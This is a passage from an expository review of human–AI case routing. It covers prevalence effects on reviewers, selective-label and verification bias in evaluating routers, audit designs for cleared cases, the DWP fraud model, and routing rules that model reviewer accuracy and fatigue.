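Radiologists in Sweden showed a larger change. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used 758 mammograms from past screening, half from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three radiologists reread them without knowing the share of cancers. As in Swedish screening, two people read each exam, and two of the radiologists discussed any exam that either reader had flagged. Six weeks later, they repeated the process with an AI that scored each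 exam and marked suspicious regions.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Rereading without AI, half of exams with cancer | 81% | 67% |
| Rereading with AI, half of exams with cancer | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the readers gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and subconsciously became more willing to recall women. This fits the direction of the change but not its size. Under the equal-width version of the theory, a lower criterion alone could have raised sensitivity to 81% while leaving specificity at about 94%, so most of the fall in specificity to 67% needs another explanation.

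Missing information may explain the discrepancy. The original readers knew about earlier biopsies and any symptoms the women had reported. The study readers did not, and they also saw no earlier mammograms. Part of the discrepancy may instead come from the theory's assumption that positives and negatives vary equally. If cancers vary more in appearance than healthy breasts do, a shift in the criterion can look like a change in skill.

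There is also little evidence that readers become steadily more willing to report abnormalities as they work through an enriched set. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six radiology studies in which 41% to 76% of cases were abnormal. Sensitivity fell by eight percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 chest CT scans. If readers had been learning that abnormalities were common, they should have missed fewer of them. Fatigue may have hidden such learning in the long sessions, as sensitivity rose by 15 points in sessions of only 27 mammograms.

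Al-Bazzaz and colleagues warn that AI triage could change radiologists' judgment in the same way, by giving them lists of high-risk exams. But no ordinary triage queue would contain 50% cancers. In the Spanish trial, cancer was detected in about 0.7% of everyone screened and about 2% of the exams that radiologists read. By the formula, with $d' = 2$, a rise from 0.7% to 2% should lower the criterion by about 0.5, compared with 2.5 for a rise from 0.7% to 50%.

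Real readers might respond even less. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, shifts grew roughly in proportion to the difference in prevalence measured in percentage points. If that pattern holds at low prevalence, a rise of 1.3 points would have almost no effect, although it nearly triples the number of cancers per exam. This remains uncertain because every comparison included a prevalence near 50%. We therefore know much more about moving from a laboratory test, where about half the cases are positive, to a setting where positives are rare than about moving between two low prevalences. Clearing low-risk screening exams usually involves the second kind of change.

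### AI advice when positives are rare

An AI's advice can pull reviewers back towards the criterion they use in ordinary work. In the Swedish study, the AI's threshold was set to match the specificity of an average radiologist in normal screening. After seeing its output, readers withdrew their flag in 168 readings and added a flag in only six. Most of the withdrawn flags were false alarms, but in 57 of the 168 readings the woman had cancer. In ordinary screening, the same changes would nearly always be right because so few of the women have cancer.

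Prevalence also affects how useful a second opinion is. MedPath's *Project 3 Example*, a registry entry for a series of experiments by Wolfe's group, describes people making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram, with help from a simulated AI. When the AI acted as a second reader, performance fell at low prevalence. A registry summary is weaker evidence than a published paper, but the result is plausible.

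Suppose the AI and the reviewer each have $d' = 2$ and make independent errors, and the AI keeps its threshold at the midpoint. The AI flags a case when the reviewer has called it negative but the AI classifies it as positive. At 50% prevalence, with the reviewer's criterion also at the midpoint, half of these flags are correct. At 10% prevalence, with the reviewer's criterion at its best level, only about a quarter are. Reviewers who still defer to the flags as often as before will add many false alarms, and those who learn to dismiss them will gain little from the AI. A designer could raise the AI's threshold to suit the lower prevalence, but the AI would then catch fewer of the reviewer's misses.

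### When people do worse on the common class

Pesenti and colleagues directly tested whether a lopsided deferral queue changes people's judgment. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 226, after excluding those who had left the experiment's browser tab more than once. Each participant viewed 150 galaxy pictures that a router had deferred and judged whether each galaxy was smooth, fading evenly from its centre, or non-smooth, with visible structure such as spiral arms.

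One group of participants saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, another saw 90% smooth ones and a third saw 90% non-smooth ones. The pictures for all three groups came from the same pools. Participants knew that an AI had passed the pictures to them because it rated a human decision as safer or better. They didn't know the mix and received no feedback on their answers.

| Mix of pictures | Smooth galaxies judged correctly | Non-smooth galaxies judged correctly | All pictures |
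|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the other numbers. Accuracy on smooth galaxies fell from 72% to 62% when they became the majority, a drop far too large to be due to chance. It rose to 79% when they became the minority, but that rise could be due to chance. Non-smooth galaxies showed the same pattern, with the lowest accuracy when they were common.

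The participants made more mistakes on the common class, whereas the prevalence effect predicts more on the rare class. If the rare class were a disease, they would have produced few misses and many false alarms. All three groups could tell the galaxies apart almost equally well, with a $d'$ of about 1.2 to 1.4, but those with a lopsided mix had shifted their criterion toward naming the rare class. This was the wrong direction, because someone who ignored the pictures and always named the common class would have been right 90% of the time.

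The paper's main statistical test showed no overall difference between the groups. The test in effect gives the two classes equal weight, so the gain on the rare class offsets the loss on the common one. A real queue contains nine common cases for every rare one, so the gain would not offset the ten-point drop in accuracy.

### The test-taker's effect and other explanations

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and adjusted their answers to fit. They call this the test-taker's effect, after students who change a correct "B" on a multiple-choice test because the last four answers were also "B". The accuracy figures above are consistent with such an expectation, since they imply that participants who saw 90% smooth galaxies called only about 57% of the pictures smooth.

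To look for the effect more directly, the researchers examined participants' switches from one answer to the other. In the lopsided groups, the longer a participant had given the same answer, the more likely the switch was to be wrong. The balanced group did not show this pattern. Long runs may have made people uneasy and led them to switch without good reason.

But the same pattern could appear even if participants paid no attention to runs. In the group with 90% smooth galaxies, a long run usually consists of "smooth" answers, so it ends with a switch to "non-smooth", which is wrong about 80% of the time because so few galaxies are non-smooth. Short runs more often end with a switch back to "smooth", which is nearly always right. If each answer were independent of the previous one, accuracy at a switch would fall from about 64% after a single answer to about 43% after five identical ones.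 The analysis adjusted for differences between pictures, which may remove some of this effect but probably not all. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and don't regard it as conclusive.

Another possible explanation is prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen their idea of a category as examples of it become rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items along a continuous scale without feedback. When one category became rare, people began to include borderline items they had previously left out. Lyu and colleagues later found that feedback reversed this, making people reluctant to use the rare category. A person who is told that nearly all their negative answers are correct learns that positives are rare, but without feedback they may wonder whether they are missing some.

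This explanation fits the galaxy task, since smoothness is a matter of degree and participants had no feedback. It also fits the broader evidence that feedback after every answer strengthens the usual prevalence effect. But in the search experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, a lack of feedback generally weakened or removed the effect and did not reliably reverse it. A reviewer looking for a small tumour may therefore behave differently from one deciding whether a whole image belongs to a category.

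Feedback can't be the only difference, however. The students in Epping and colleagues' blood-cell experiment also sorted images into two categories without feedback in the main task, yet they missed more cancerous cells when those were rare. Unlike the galaxy participants, they had practised with feedback and been told the mix. Knowing the mix may make people favour the common answer, but this is a guess, because neither experiment varied whether people knew it.

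The timing of the mistakes doesn't show which explanation is right. Accuracy in the galaxy task stayed flat across blocks of 50 pictures. It should have changed if participants had gradually come to doubt their answers or widened their idea of the rare class. Either they adapted within the first few dozen pictures or they expected an even mix from the start. Seeing six example galaxies of each class before the task may have encouraged that expectation.

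The result might not extend to professional reviewers. The participants were lay people who spent about ten minutes on an unfamiliar task, and the correct answers were majority votes by earlier volunteers, so some of their "mistakes" may have been reasonable disagreements about borderline galaxies. Radiologists know from years of experience how rare cancer is, so they would be less likely to assume that half of their cases are positive. A new content moderator who knows only that the posts were difficult for the AI might well assume this. Pesenti and colleagues propose warning reviewers that the queue may be lopsided. The designer could also state the actual mix or add cases with known answers to the queue, but if the theory is right, telling reviewers that positives are rare would make them raise fewer false alarms but miss more positives.

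## What can the records of reviewed cases not show?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the correct answer for every case, but the operator of a working system usually knows it only for the cases that someone reviewed. If the AI wrongly clears a case, nobody reviews it, so the mistake is not recorded. Records like these have selective labels, meaning they contain the true answer only for cases that an earlier decision selected for checking.

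Take an invented system that looks for faults. The AI clears 9,000 of 10,000 cases and sends the other 1,000 to reviewers, who find 180 faults. The operator knows that at least 18% of the queue is faulty, but probably cares more about the catch rate, the share of all faults that the system finds. If $M$ is the number of faults among the cleared cases, and reviewers find every fault in the queue, then

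$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{180}{180 + M}$$

Nothing in the records limits $M$, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 2%, if all the cleared cases are faulty, to 100%, if they are all sound. Any other rate that the operator calculates from the queue, such as how often the AI and the reviewers agree, may also be quite different for the cleared cases.

### Bail, loans and biopsies

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail decisions as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases them. When an algorithm recommends releasing someone whom the judge jailed, nobody can check whether that person would have returned. The judge may also have noticed something that isn't in the file, so jailed defendants may be riskier than released ones who look the same on paper.

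The gap in the records affects only one kind of disagreement. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a lender that wanted to compare an AI with its loan officers. Repayment data showed who was right when the AI would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there was no repayment data when the AI would have approved a loan that an officer had refused. Without further assumptions, an analyst can only work out the best and worst cases for the second group, as with the 2% and 100% above. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also arrives at a range when the decision-maker may have seen unrecorded information.

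Routing by an AI avoids part of this problem, because the router selects cases using inputs that the operator can record, so no private hunch affects the selection. But under a fixed threshold, cleared cases have no chance of review. The usual statistical remedy, reweighting the reviewed cases until they resemble all cases, then doesn't work, because it requires every kind of case to have some chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this requirement is rarely realistic with selective labels, because the cases people find easiest to dismiss never get a label.

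Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. It arises when doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients whose first test was positive. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias their authors hadn't recognised.

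Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied most patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. If the biopsied patients are typical of others with the same scan result, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have cancer, as do 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan then detects 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

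The corrected figure depends heavily on a few patients. The corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, and 87% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a real study of a test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. They calculate that a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

### Auditing the cleared cases

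The operator of the invented system can do the same calculation with better data by having people check a random sample of cleared cases. Random selection matters because doctors presumably had a reason to biopsy those 40 patients with normal scans, so the patients may not have been typical.

Suppose an audit of 300 cleared cases finds 3 faults, or 1%. That implies about 90 faults among all 9,000 cleared cases and a catch rate of 180 out of 270, or 67%. The estimated catch rate would have been 75% with two faults and 60% with four. The 95% interval for the fault rate is about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the AI may have cleared between about 19 and 260 faulty cases.

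| Cleared cases audited | Faults found | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 67% | 41% to 91% |
| 1,200 | 12 | 67% | 53% to 79% |

The larger audit makes the interval about half as wide but takes four times the work. It would also involve more cases than the queue, which may defeat the purpose of having a router.

A cheaper way to gain precision is to audit more of the cases where the AI was less sure. The audit is still fair as long as the operator knows each case's probability of selection and corrects for it:

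$$\text{estimated missed faults} = \sum_{\text{faults found}} \frac{1}{\text{probability of selection}}$$

A fault with a one-in-five chance of selection therefore counts as five faults, because on average four others like it went unselected.

Suppose the AI was doubtful about 1,000 of the cleared cases and confident about the other 8,000, and the operator audits 150 from each group. Each fault found in the doubtful group then counts as 6.7 faults, and each fault found in the confident group counts as 53. If the audit finds 12 faults among the doubtful cases and none among the confident ones, the estimate is 80 missed faults and a catch rate of 69%. Without this weighting, 12 faults in 300 audited cases would give an estimate of 360 missed faults.

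If 80 of the 90 missed faults are in the doubtful group, this design cuts the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, from about 51 faults to about 31. A simple random audit would need roughly 780 cases to match that. But the improvement depends on the AI's errors falling mostly in the doubtful group. Finding no faults in 150 confident cases doesn't rule out a fault rate of 2.4% in that group. A rate that high would mean about 190 more missed faults and a catch rate of about 40%, no better than the bottom of the interval from the simple audit. If the AI makes confident mistakes, perhaps on cases unlike its training data, this design will look more precise than it is.

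### Checking benefit payments in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offers Universal Credit advances, which people can receive before their first regular benefit payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a model that estimates the risk of fraud in each request. DWP emphasises that a person always decides whether to pay the requests the model rates as high-risk. Other requests can go through automatically, unless a separate fraud control stops them. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the 2024–25 financial year.

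DWP also sends staff a random control group of requests mixed in with the high-risk ones. Staff see no risk rating and don't know that a model generated the referral, so they have no obvious reason to check the control cases less carefully. DWP compared staff decisions on the two kinds of referral and found the model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

That ratio is useful, but it isn't a catch rate. If the control group represents all requests, and "three times as effective" means that staff find fraud three times as often in the model's referrals, then

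$$\text{catch rate} = 3 \times \text{share of requests referred}$$

A model that referred 1% of requests would catch about 3% of the fraud, and one that referred 10% would catch about 30%. DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the fraud it catches.

DWP seems to know the total amount of fraud only roughly. Schofield, the department's most senior official, says in a letter to Parliament, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), that it has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact share of requests that are fraudulent. It infers the amount from wider fraud statistics, which gave a range of £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. Schofield puts the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. The model could therefore be catching nearly all the fraud that gets past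 other controls or only a few per cent of it. The control group could in principle narrow this down, but it may be too small, since its stated purpose is to guard against human bias and DWP uses it to compare hit rates.

Records of reviewed cases can show that a router sends reviewers too many cases of some kind, but not whether it misses cases that needed review. The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although staff were equally likely to reject the referred requests of both groups. The model was also more likely to refer people in some age groups than people aged 35 to 44, though those referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP decided to retrain the model. But the assessment's outcome measure covers only high-risk referrals, so it can't show whether the model misses more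 fraud in one group than in another. It also counts a referral as correct if staff denied payment, even when the refusal was a mistake.

### When reviewers' decisions become training data

DWP's model learns from the outcomes of past requests, and many other systems learn from past decisions too. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system in which a language model either answers a query or defers it to an expert, and the router that makes this choice learns while the system is running. The router receives the right answer only for queries it defers, and only after the expert has answered them. If such a router becomes wrongly confident about some type of query and stops deferring those queries, it also stops receiving the answers that would correct its error.

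A pattern that a model learns from checked cases can be reversed in unchecked ones. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports on three AI models trained on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency patients whose doctors had sent them for cardiac catheterization, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which patients would then need a blocked artery opened or bypassed. Among tested patients, the models ranked a random patient who did need this above a random patient who did not 74% to 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For untested patients, the researchers instead checked the models' scores against serious cardiac events in the next 30 days. The figure fell to between 38% and 48%, so patients with lower scores were somewhat more likely to have an event.

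The explanation starts with the patients whose ECG looks normal. Doctors send few of them for an invasive test unless something else is worrying, such as severe symptoms or a blood result. Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG, and those worrying signs often point to it. In the researchers' main simulation, doctors test 81.5% of patients who have hidden disease and the most normal-looking ECG, but only 13.5% of those with the same ECG and no hidden disease. Among tested patients with that ECG, the odds of hidden disease are therefore

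$$\text{odds among all such patients} \times \frac{81.5\%}{13.5\%} \approx 6 \times \text{odds among all such patients}$$

Among patients with a normal ECG, the odds of disease are about a fifth as high in those who weren't tested as in the whole group. Doctors test 90% of patients with the most abnormal ECG, whether or not they have the disease, so the odds are the same in tested and untested patients. A model trained on tested patients therefore learns to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign, which is wrong for untested patients.

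The outcome used for untested patients was a stand-in for missed heart disease and differed from the one the models were trained to predict, which could account for some of the drop. But Schubert and colleagues also trained models on a separate group of patients, using different diagnoses. Those trained to predict forms of heart disease visible on an ECG still ranked patients correctly 68% to 71% of the time, while one trained to predict unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, did so only 31% of the time. A poor stand-in alone would probably have lowered the accuracy of all of them.

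A router that selects cases using only the AI's inputs wouldn't cause this reversal, since hidden symptoms couldn't affect its choice. But cases often reach real queues in other ways. If nurses can send a cleared patient to a specialist because something seems wrong, the queue will contain healthy-looking patients who are unusually likely to be ill, and a model retrained on that queue could make the same mistake.

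### Wrong labels that agree with the AI

Reviewers can also mislabel cases, and if they saw the AI's verdict, their mistakes will tend to match the AI's. Suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 routed cases, the answers are yes or no, the AI is right on 600 cases, reviewers would be right on 750 without its help, and both would be wrong on 150. The operator then records the reviewers' answers as the truth.

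| | Reviewers don't see the AI's verdict | Reviewers adopt it in a third of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 750 | 700 |
| Labels that agree with the AI | 650 | 767 |
| AI mistakes that the labels confirm | 150 | 233 |

The AI's true accuracy on these cases is 60% in both columns, but measured against the labels, it appears to be 65% in the first and 77% in the second. Reviewers made the AI look more accurate by copying it, and the operator might respond by letting it decide more cases on its own.

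If the operator retrains the AI on these labels, 233 of its 400 mistakes will be labeled correct in the training data. The new version will probably be more confident about similar cases, so more of them will pass the threshold and skip review. Those errors will then no longer appear in the queue, and the queue's error rate may fall.

There is some experimental support for one step of this loop, in which a model learns the errors in human labels. Epping and colleagues ran a contest on a medical labelling app in which people classified white blood cells, a fifth of them cancerous. When participants gave yes-or-no answers and a fifth of the cells used for feedback were also cancerous, the combined labels from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Neural networks trained on those labels missed 24% of the cancerous cells in new images, so they inherited most of the bias. Their probabilities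 were also less accurate than the labels they had learned from, which would matter for a router that relies on confidence. Participants saw no AI verdicts, so their errors were not copied from an AI. Copied errors might be harder for the AI's next version to unlearn, because they follow a pattern it already has.

### Reviewers who never hear what happened

Reviewers learn from selective labels too. When they accept a wrong verdict, the agreement feels the same as being right, and when they overrule a right one, they see no sign of the mistake. In the earlier example, reviewers gained from advice only if they followed right advice more than 2.5 times as often as wrong advice. They can hardly learn to do this, however many cases they judge, if they never find out which advice was right.

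Reviewers who get feedback on only some of their decisions may draw the wrong conclusion from it. A benefit claimant whose request is refused can appeal, but someone who receives a fraudulent payment will keep quiet. Staff who learn of their errors only through appeals would find out about their false alarms but not their misses, and could reasonably conclude that they should refuse fewer requests. In Epping and colleagues' contest, participants got feedback on about a third of the images, because experts had already labelled those. They got none on the rest, as is normal for reviewers judging cases whose answers nobody knows yet.

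### Faults that a random audit misses

An audit counts only the faults that the auditors can see. If they find only half of the faults in the cleared cases, then 3 faults in 300 imply about 180 missed faults, not 90, and the catch rate falls from 67% to 50%. This is plausible because people and AI tend to fail on the same cases. Auditing more cases wouldn't help, because the interval would narrow around the wrong number.

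The auditors may also miss a larger share of faults in cleared cases than the same people do in the queue. Faults make up about 1% of the cleared cases in the example and 18% of the queue, and people usually miss a larger share of positives when positives are rare. Auditors who know that the AI cleared a case have another reason to clear it themselves. DWP's practice of mixing control cases into ordinary referrals probably reduces both problems.

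False alarms can distort an audit just as badly. An auditor who wrongly reports a fault in 1% of sound cases would find about 3 "faults" in 300 cases with no faults at all. If $s$ is the share of real faults that auditors find and $f$ is the share of sound cases that they wrongly report, the true fault rate is

$$\frac{\text{reported fault rate} - f}{s - f}$$

With a reported rate of 1%, $s = 80\%$ and $f = 0.5\%$, the true rate is about 0.6%, or 57 missed faults. But an operator can only measure $s$ and $f$ on cases where the truth is known some other way. Checking every reported fault a second time would remove most false alarms with little work, because few faults are reported, but it would not find the faults that the auditors passed.

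In some fields the definitive check is too harmful or intrusive to apply to a random sample of cases. A hospital can ask radiologists to reread 300 cleared mammograms, but it can't biopsy 300 women with no sign of cancer, so it gets a second opinion on each mammogram without confirming who has cancer. Waiting for outcomes helps somewhat. Researchers can count the cancers diagnosed within two years of a screening exam, for example, but by then the hospital may have replaced the AI that cleared the mammograms.

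## How can the routing rule allow for the way people respond?

The ideal rule from the first section compares the AI's chance of being right on a case with the reviewer's, and treats the reviewer's chance as fixed. In practice, that chance also depends on what the AI shows reviewers, how long they have been working and how many other cases they have to judge. Researchers have proposed routing rules that allow for each of these factors, though they have tested only the first kind with people working under it.

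### One curve for people's behaviour

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a method for yes-or-no decisions that requires measuring a single curve. The curve, $V(x)$, is the share of cases people judge correctly when the AI gives them a probability $x$ that the answer is "yes". The researchers call it a sufficient statistic because the designer needs to know nothing else about people's behaviour. For a given curve, the best policy is the same whether people ignore the AI because they distrust it or because they overrate themselves.

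The designer first calibrates the AI, by grouping past cases with similar scores and replacing each score with the share of "yes" answers in its group. People then judge a sample of cases while looking at these calibrated estimates, which gives the curve. Next, the designer compares people with the AI at each value of $x$. An AI that gives "yes" a 30% chance should answer "no", and will be right 70% of the time. The rule is therefore to send a case to a person when

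$$V(x) \ge \max\{x,\, 1-x\}$$

This looks much like the ideal rule, but the left side now comes from people who could see the AI's estimate.

The designer also has to decide whether reviewers see the exact estimate, a rough category or nothing. The best choice depends on the shape of the curve. If the curve is convex, bending upwards like a bowl, exact estimates are best. If it has a hump, reviewers do better with a vaguer message over that range, perhaps because a precise estimate makes them stop examining the case themselves.

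To calculate the accuracy of untried policies, the method must make the strong assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the average probability that a message implies. If a message covers two equally common groups of cases, one at 50% and the other at 90%, people should do as well with it as with a message of exactly 70%. A designer who wants to hide the estimates and tell reviewers only that 57% of the queue is "yes" can then read the expected accuracy off the curve at 0.57.

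### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. Participants were recruited online in the United States, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's estimate for every one.

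People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as almost certainly true than on those it rated closest to 50%.

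The curve was roughly convex, so the predicted best policy was for the AI to decide every statement with an estimate below 33% or above 69%, and for people to see the estimate and judge the rest. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants each worked under this policy and four others.

| Policy | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI settles confident cases, people see its estimates on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
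| AI settles confident cases, people judge the rest without estimates | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see exact estimates | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |

For the first two policies, the second-stage figures combine people's accuracy on the queue with the AI's known accuracy on the statements it settled. All five forecasts were within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy. The policy with the highest forecast accuracy also had the highest measured accuracy, 1.6 points above the AI alone and 2.6 points above people who made every decision with the AI's help.

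A forecast based on people who never saw the AI's estimates would have been much less accurate for some of these policies. Without estimates, participants were right on about 61% of the statements that the AI rated as probably false. With a rough estimate, they were right on 73%, as the curve had implied.

The largest prediction error was for people working without estimates, who did better than expected. This is probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people, contrary to the assumption. The effect was small here because people and the AI mostly relied on different evidence. Among statements with the same true answer, the correlation between people's assessments and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20.

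A radiologist and an AI that read the same X-ray might share far more information. In the extreme case, the reviewer sees exactly what the AI sees. If the AI's estimate for every case is 50%, the reviewer can only guess. But if the message "50%" is shown for a mixture of cases that the AI puts at 0% and 100%, the reviewer gets all of them right, although the average is the same. The method would need fresh testing before anyone used it in such a setting. Participants also saw the right answer after every statement, which few working reviewers do.

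### Should reviewers see an unsure AI's estimate?

The recommended policy shows people the AI's estimates in the cases where the AI is unsure. This seems to conflict with the camera-trap experiment, where showing the AI's predictions on deferred pictures lowered accuracy, and with the radiology experiment, where uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because showing the estimates added only 0.2 points in the fact-checking experiment, which could easily be chance. The curve is nearly flat over the range people judged, so an estimate of 45% or 60% made little difference to their accuracy. The camera-trap participants saw which answer the AI favored, and a plain "no animal" can look much more certain than "45%", even when the AI's confidence is low.

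This doesn't explain the radiologists, who did see probabilities and seem to have made a different mistake. Agarwal and colleagues fitted the same simple model to both groups. The correct weight for independent evidence is again 1. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.87. The fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence 0.8 and their own 1.6, so their main problem was overconfidence. For example, 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. This is a guess based on two experiments that also differed in the task and in how much evidence people shared with the AI.

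Hiding the estimates also saved time. Averaged over all statements, including those the AI settled, people spent about 20 seconds per statement when they saw the estimates and 16 when they did not, partly because the policy without estimates sent them fewer statements. A designer who hasn't measured the curve should probably hide an unsure AI's estimate, because the possible gain from showing it looks small compared with the possible loss. Hiding it may be riskier where reviewers still see the AI's other predictions for the same patient, because clinicians in the hospital experiment left more illnesses untreated when some predictions were missing.

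The answer changes if people have to make every decision, for instance because the law requires it. In that case, the AI's estimates raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, and estimates given as three rough levels worked as well as exact percentages.

People gave the AI too little influence, but Agarwal and colleagues calculate that exaggerating its estimates to compensate would not help once people learned what the numbers really meant. If the AI showed 100% whenever the true figure was 75% or more, accuracy would be 74.7% while people took the numbers at face value, compared with 73.5% from honest estimates. Once people understood the exaggeration, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, because the exaggeration had only removed information.

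### When the AI improves

The same curve can give a rough forecast for a better AI. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model that had web access. Sol by itself was right on 86.4% of statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web access |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see estimates | 74.1% | 83.0% |
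| Best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

These calculations use a sample of 5,000 statements, so the GPT-4o figures differ slightly from those above. With Sol, people would still judge about one statement in seven, but they would add less than half a point to the AI's accuracy. Letting them judge every statement would lower accuracy by more than three points.

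The calculation assumes that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The statements that leave a better AI unsure may be harder for people too, in which case the calculation overstates even the small remaining gain. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that in 12 the official answer was wrong or ambiguous.

### Following the reviewer's recent record

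The curve describes an average over a session, but reviewers may be sharper at nine in the morning than at noon. Mou and colleagues let the router take this into account. Their rule sends case $x$ to the reviewer when

$$P(M_t = Y \mid X = x,\, H_t) \;\ge\; \max_y P(Y = y \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the reviewer's answer at position $t$ in the session, and $H_t$ is the information the router has about the session so far, including which of the reviewer's earlier answers were right. The right side doesn't change, because the AI doesn't tire. A drop in the reviewer's accuracy matters only if it leaves them less accurate than the AI.

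The router is a neural network that takes as input each case and a record of whether the reviewer's last checked answer was right. The record changes only when the router sends a case to the reviewer and someone later checks the answer.

For a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, the researchers simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed the patterns of three online workers, who had each labelled 200 pictures. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse, another had a brief lapse, and the third improved at first and declined later.

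| Worker's pattern | Router that ignores time | Router that follows the session |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp late decline | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Brief lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Gradual change | 93.9% | 94.8% |

The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the workers' real answers, though the third worker's gain could be due to chance, since there were only 200 answers.

Most of the improvement depended little on the reviewer's record. When the researchers withheld all information about earlier answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. The router had learned during training when each worker usually got worse, so the position in the session was nearly enough information. A simpler version with a separate deferral setting for each position did about as well. The record helped more when the simulated reviewer departed from the usual pattern, but it added at most 0.58 points even during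 a sudden drop of 15 points.

A real router could rarely predict that someone would lose concentration after 120 pictures. The three workers were also unusual. Of the 2,571 people who labelled these pictures, only 18 became more than ten points less accurate between the first and second halves of their sessions, and the researchers chose the three from that group. The gain would be much smaller for a typical worker.

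### How much do reviewers tire?

Mou and colleagues cite two radiology studies. In a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, Alshabibi and colleagues found that specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, meaning that readers raised more false alarms. Vosshenrich and colleagues compared 117,402 preliminary reports by radiologists in training with the final versions that senior staff had reviewed. The two versions matched less closely as the day went on, with a partial recovery around midday that weakened towards the end of the week. Senior staff may change a report's wording without finding an error, so the similarity between versions isn't a direct measure of accuracy.

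A simulated radiologist judged chest X-rays over a working week, following the pattern from the second study. When the routing rule took the time of day into account, the system's score rose from 0.792 to 0.836. The score is the probability that the system ranks a random X-ray with a given finding above one without it, averaged over 14 findings.

But the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to get this result. They first scaled it to the range of accuracy seen among real radiologists, 69.5% to 88.5%, and found the changes too small to affect which cases the router should send. They then amplified the changes until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, and describe the result as a stress test. Their first calculation suggests that a router for ordinary radiology could ignore the time of day and lose little.

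A router that rarely sends cases to a tired reviewer collects little evidence of when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check, which would slightly reduce accuracy but provide better information. They also warn that employers could use these records to monitor individual workers.

Loss of skill would be harder to handle. If an AI takes over most of the cases, reviewers may get worse over months for lack of practice. A routing rule based only on who is more accurate today could then send them even fewer cases, which would make the problem worse. The simulations cover at most a working week and leave this out.

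### When every routed case affects the others

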